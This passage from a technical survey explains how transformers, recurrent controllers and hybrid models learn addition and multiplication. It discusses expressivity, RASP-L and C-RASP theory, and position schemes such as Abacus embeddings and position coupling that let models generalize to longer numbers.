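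The networks are small recurrent controllers, not transformers, and they use the grid as external memory. A controller trained on 250 decimal additions of at most three digits went on to add 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two such numbers made entirely of nines takes about 50 million steps, all of which it got right. Papazov and colleagues then extracted discrete controllers from the trained networks and proved that these add and multiply correctly at every length. (For the neural networks themselves, the proof needs extra assumptions.)

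Even these traces don't rule out wrong solutions. Papazov and colleagues built faulty controllers for binary arithmetic that match the expert on every input of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent these controllers, yet five of six configurations in each of the larger sweeps passed the long tests. Why gradient descent tends to find the general rule is an open question. But a variant whose weights are probabilities failed to fit even small decimal training sets, although it can also represent the decimal algorithms.

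### Does expressivity predict performance after all?

Merrill, Li and colleagues argue in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that designers should make an architecture as expressive as they can, provided it remains trainable and scalable, and trust the optimizer to find a good fit. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size memory at every token.

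In theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps between variables, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A recurrent network can, but its fixed memory can't hold an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid of the two can do both, and can also use the swapped variables to look up items in the list.

Small models trained on these tasks behaved as predicted. The transformer's accuracy at tracking swaps fell quickly as the series got longer, the recurrent network failed to recall items from long lists, and only the hybrid reliably handled the combined task. The recurrent layers can represent a swap because they can flip the sign of part of their memory. When Merrill and colleagues removed this ability, the recurrent network's accuracy after 64 updates was 21%, about what guessing among five values gives. These results strongly support the theory,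 although the training data for the two tasks with swaps included checks of the intermediate state, much like the extra targets that made multiplication learnable.

The full-size hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues also trained a series of smaller models and fitted their error with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

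where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. To make the last term equally small, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens.

To explain this, they treat language as many small tasks. A model learns a task it can express from a certain number of examples, but has to memorize many more cases for a task it can't express. This makes $B$ larger for a less expressive architecture. The explanation is plausible, but it can fit the same measured gap under different assumptions. If the hybrid can express everything and an inexpressible task takes 100 times as many examples, the gap means the transformer can't express about 8% of tasks. If such a task takes ten times as many, the figure is 20%.

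One of Merrill and colleagues' own experiments also counts against the idea that expressivity explains the hybrids' gain. Hybrids without the swap feature, which are probably less expressive, improved with scale about as well as hybrids with it. They acknowledge that another property of the recurrent layers, such as more stable training, may be responsible for part of the gain.

The theory makes no prediction for arithmetic, because addition and multiplication are in TC0 and transformers can already express them, given enough width or filler tokens. On DM Math, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished base models scored almost the same, 23.6 for Olmo 3 and 23.4 for the hybrid.

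## Do the constructions predict which models handle longer numbers?

Circuit classes such as TC0 are too coarse to predict how well a trained model does arithmetic. Narrower classes of programs have done better at predicting *length generalization*, which means correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data.

### Perfect at ten digits, wrong at eleven

A trained adder can be perfect at one length and fail at the next because its training data fit more than one rule. In "653+049=", matching digits are four positions apart. They are 11 apart for ten-digit numbers and 12 apart for eleven-digit numbers. If training stops at ten digits, a network that has memorized the distance for each length gets every training example right but hasn't learned the distance for eleven-digit numbers.

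In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of failure. They shifted the training examples around the context window so that every position vector received training. On plain addition, their models still did no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than those in training, so untrained position vectors can't explain the failure.

Hand-set adders fail at longer lengths for other reasons. The five-parameter adder's position code repeats every 11 positions, so eleven-digit numbers no longer line up. An adder that keeps the whole sum in one 64-bit floating-point number, as Litzenberger's does, runs out of precision at 17 digits. It would compute 10,000,000,000,000,000 + 1 as 10,000,000,000,000,000, because neighboring values in that range are 2 apart. A builder can work out both limits in advance, but doing the same for a trained network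 would require a theory of which algorithm training finds.

### A language for learnable programs

Zhou and colleagues proposed such a theory in 2023. They conjecture that a decoder trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One set of weights can solve the task at every length.
- A short program in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP, solves it.
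- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The last condition matters in practice. Models trained to count from one number to another generalized well when the training sequences varied in length, but not at all when they were all the same length.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer can represent but would not easily learn. Its values are 8-bit integers, so no RASP-L program can store a ten-digit sum as a single value. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighboring one, but it can't add positions or divide them by two.

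Plain addition runs into these limits in two ways. The position of a matching digit depends on how long the numbers are, so finding it requires arithmetic on positions, which is forbidden. The model also has to write the highest digit first, although that digit depends on carries from the lowest. Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program for this format, though that doesn't prove none exists.

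*Index hints*, which are labels for the columns, solve the first problem. Reversing the answer solves the second. With both, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes "a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=d2c0b7a0". Suppose the network has just printed the label b and needs the hundreds digit:

1. At each digit of the second number, the program has already looked up the same label in the first number and added the digit that follows it. The column sums are 0, 6, 9 and 12 for a, b, c and d.
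2. It looks up the sum for b, which is 6.
3. It looks up the sum for the previous label, c, which is 9, and the digit printed there, which is 0. A sum above 9 means a carry, and so does a sum of exactly 9 with a printed 0. The answer is therefore 6 + 1 = 7.

Each lookup finds an earlier copy of a token and reads what comes after it. Transformers learn this operation easily, and researchers call a circuit that does it an *induction head*. The carry rule is the one that hand-set column-wise adders use.

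However, the labels can run out. The published program encodes them as −100, −101 and so on, and 8-bit integers go no lower than −128, so the program as written covers only 29 columns.

Models trained on reversed addition with hints generalized well. Most of the 20 trained models could add 50-digit numbers perfectly once training included numbers of more than 40 digits, even when a carry had to pass through every column. Models trained with hints but the usual digit order generalized on random sums but failed on carry chains longer than those in training. A RASP-L program for the usual order exists, but it is much longer because it has to find where each run of nines ends. When Zhou and colleagues trained on an even mix of carry-chain lengths, models using the usual order generalized too.

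The conjecture also fitted the results for sorting, counting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string without repeats. All four tasks have short RASP-L programs, and models generalized to longer inputs on all of them. Writing out its working helped the model with parity but hurt it on finding the most frequent symbol, where the working itself had no short program. These interventions are better evidence than the original list of easy and hard tasks, because Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to design them. However, the addition experiments extrapolated only a short way, from just over 40 digits to 50.

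*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the link between short programs and easy learning. A large transformer with random weights starts out mixing many computations chaotically, so training might never find a short program even if one exists. Zhou and colleagues claim only that RASP-L predicts the outcome, not that trained weights resemble a compiled program. Changing the architecture can also help with tasks that have no known program. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets the number of repeated steps depend on the problem, and reports better results than its baselines on addition, parity and copying.

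### From conjecture to theorem

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program can do a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with C-RASP, the counting language in which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues state their bounds on training data. The paper adds *periodic* positional information, such as whether a position is odd or even, and *local* positional information, such as which token came just before.

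Their theorem is about an idealized learner. For each context size $n$, let $U_n$ be the set of transformers that match the target function on every input of length up to $n/2$. The learner picks a $T_n$ from this set with

$$R(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T \in U_n} R(T)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the amount of purely positional attention across long distances. Width costs nothing.

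The theorem states that a single transformer-like algorithm with only periodic and local positional information can solve the task at every length if and only if the learner's penalty stays bounded and, from some $n$ on, every $T_n$ is correct up to length $n$, twice the length it was fitted to. Any C-RASP program with the same positional information meets the first of these conditions.

The proof works because a bounded penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it when the training inputs get that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

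Addition fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues prove that if the input to an algorithm of this kind is split in two, the algorithm needs only about $\log n$ bits of information from the first part to do all its calculations in the second. But when the split falls between the two numbers being added, anyone who has the sum and the second number can subtract to recover the first. The calculations in the second part therefore need all of the first number's roughly $3.3n$ bits, which is 332 bits for 100 digits. Reversing the digits doesn't change this.

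Index hints only seem to contradict this result, because the theorem assumes a fixed set of tokens, and labels drawn from a fixed set eventually have to repeat. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP. In this line of work, the vocabulary given to idealized learners can also grow during training, as it would with a growing supply of labels.

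To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The results matched the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks. The researchers also used 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized only on the 13. One of the tasks they failed looks trivial, which is to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b.

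*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that all the tasks in this battery are in TC0, so circuit complexity can't explain the difference. The pattern also holds at greater lengths in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), where models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 on languages in C-RASP and got steadily worse on the others.

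It is harder to predict how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but reports that no general method can compute the required length. A finite-precision version has an exponential bound on that length. C-RASP can therefore predict that a model will generalize if its training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't guarantee that 50 tokens is enough.

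### Putting the columns into the position code

If ordinary position codes are the obstacle, a designer can change them, but an early step was to change only the data. In 2023, Nayoung Lee, Papailiopoulos and colleagues found that printing the units digit first made small transformers more accurate and reduced the number of examples they needed. According to *Position Coupling*, their models still typically learned addition only up to the training length.

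Two methods from 2024 give all digits of the same place value the same position vector. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, *Abacus embeddings*. This method writes every number with the units digit first and counts positions from the start of each number. During training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so short numbers can train the vectors that long numbers need. After one day of training on a single GPU with numbers of up to 20 digits, a standard transformer got 92.9% of sums right on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. A version that repeats its layers and receives the input again at each one got 99.1%.

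Training reaches positions up to about 120, which is also the longest length for which McLeish and colleagues claim generalization. The vectors for later positions are untrained. On multiplication, the embeddings gave near-perfect accuracy for factors of up to 15 digits, but the models were trained on factors of those lengths.

*Position coupling* keeps the two input numbers in the usual order and reverses only the answer. It also starts the count at a random value during training. The results for sums of two numbers are:

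| Method | Training length (digits) | Test length (digits) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Abacus, standard transformer | up to 20 | up to 100 | 92.9% |
| Abacus, repeated layers | up to 20 | up to 100 | 99.1% |
| Position coupling | up to 10 | 70 | median above 95% |
| Position coupling | up to 20 | 135 | median above 95% |
| Position coupling | up to 30 | 200 | median above 95% |
| Position coupling | up to 160 | 500 | median above 95% |

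The 200 in the fifth row is the longest length the model's position table allowed. Models with index hints, trained on the same data, did not get past 50 digits and failed completely from 70 onward.

### A hand-set adder and its trained counterpart

*Position Coupling* also contains the one-layer construction that recovers carries from the printed digits. Its heads use position codes to find the right digits. In "653+049=2070", where the answer is written units first, the hundreds, tens and units digits can get position numbers 6, 7 and 8 in both inputs and in the answer. The plus and equals signs then get 9, and the answer's extra leading zero gets 5.

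Each position number becomes a code of $P$ entries, each +1 or −1, taken from its binary digits. The dot product of a code with itself is $P$, and with any other code it is at most $P - 2$. After multiplying by a constant $M$, a matching code scores at least $2M$ higher than any other. Every token stores the code of its own number and the code of the number one higher. Head 1 compares the current token's own code with the "one higher" codes of earlier tokens to find the column to add next. Head 2 compares own codes with each other to find the column just printed.

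| Current token (position number) | Digits read by head 1 | Digits read by head 2 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---:|
| = (9) | 3, 9 | none | 2 |
| 2 (8) | 5, 4 | 3, 9, 2 | 0 |
| 0 (7) | 6, 0 | 5, 4, 0 | 7 |
| 7 (6) | none | 6, 0, 7 | 0 |

Both heads also give the top score to a start token whose value is zero. In the third row, head 1 therefore averages three values and multiplies by 3, which gives 6. Head 2 averages four and multiplies by 4, which gives 9. The feed-forward layer subtracts twice the current digit from head 2's result, divides by 10 and adds the rest:

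$$6 + \frac{9 - 2\cdot 0}{10} + 0.21 = 7.11$$

For each digit $k$, eight ReLU units produce a 1 if this total lies between $k$ and $k + 0.5$ or between $k + 10$ and $k + 10.5$. In this example, the units for 7 produce the 1. The constant 0.21 keeps the total inside the right interval despite softmax leakage. The network also uses the start token to determine when to stop. After the last digit, head 2 attends only to that digit and the start token, so the start token's weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and two more ReLU units detect the change.

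To compare the hand-set transformer with a learned one, Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two digits of the next column and the other to the three digits of the column just printed, as in the hand-set version. Some resemblance is unsurprising because the shared position numbers make these digits easy to find. Matching attention also doesn't show that the feed-forward layers compute the same function.

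The constructions also fit the experiments on depth. One-layer models generalized almost perfectly to longer numbers when the numbers were padded with zeros and the answer was reversed, a format that has a one-layer construction. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models in the formats that require a more complicated algorithm. The published construction for multiplying a long number by a two-digit number has two layers. On that task, trained models with one layer failed even at the training lengths, while those with two or more generalized.

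The position codes repeat beyond the construction's maximum length. With eight-entry codes, columns 256 places apart share a code, so the heads mix digits from those columns in 300-digit sums. Softmax leakage is less of a problem because the bound in the proof grows slowly with length. It is $M \ge \tfrac12 \ln N + 3$ for $N$ tokens, or about 5.3 for 30-digit sums and 6.2 for 200-digit ones. A trained head that is slightly sharper than necessary at 30 digits could therefore still work at 200.

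### More numbers, and both factors

Adding many numbers and multiplying two long ones remained difficult. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, combined position coupling with written intermediate steps. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. Each token has two position numbers, one for its column and one linking each input number to its running total, so each new digit depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens.

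Models trained to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits still had a median accuracy of at least 90% on 30 numbers of 30 digits. Models that used the same working but either of two other position schemes failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, models trained on factors of up to ten digits had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when one factor had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15.

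*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) says that transformers have generalized to two or three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. That estimate is fair for these harder tasks but too low for adding two numbers, where both 2024 methods reached at least six times the training length.

Models with other architectures, such as the recurrent controllers that added 5,000-digit numbers, have handled much longer numbers. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba, another recurrent architecture, multiplies by writing out its steps and calling a tool. After training with first factors of up to 20 digits, it stayed accurate up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested. Transformers trained on the same worked examples generally did worse at longer lengths. One possible reason is that a recurrent model needs no position codes, so it can't run out of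 them.
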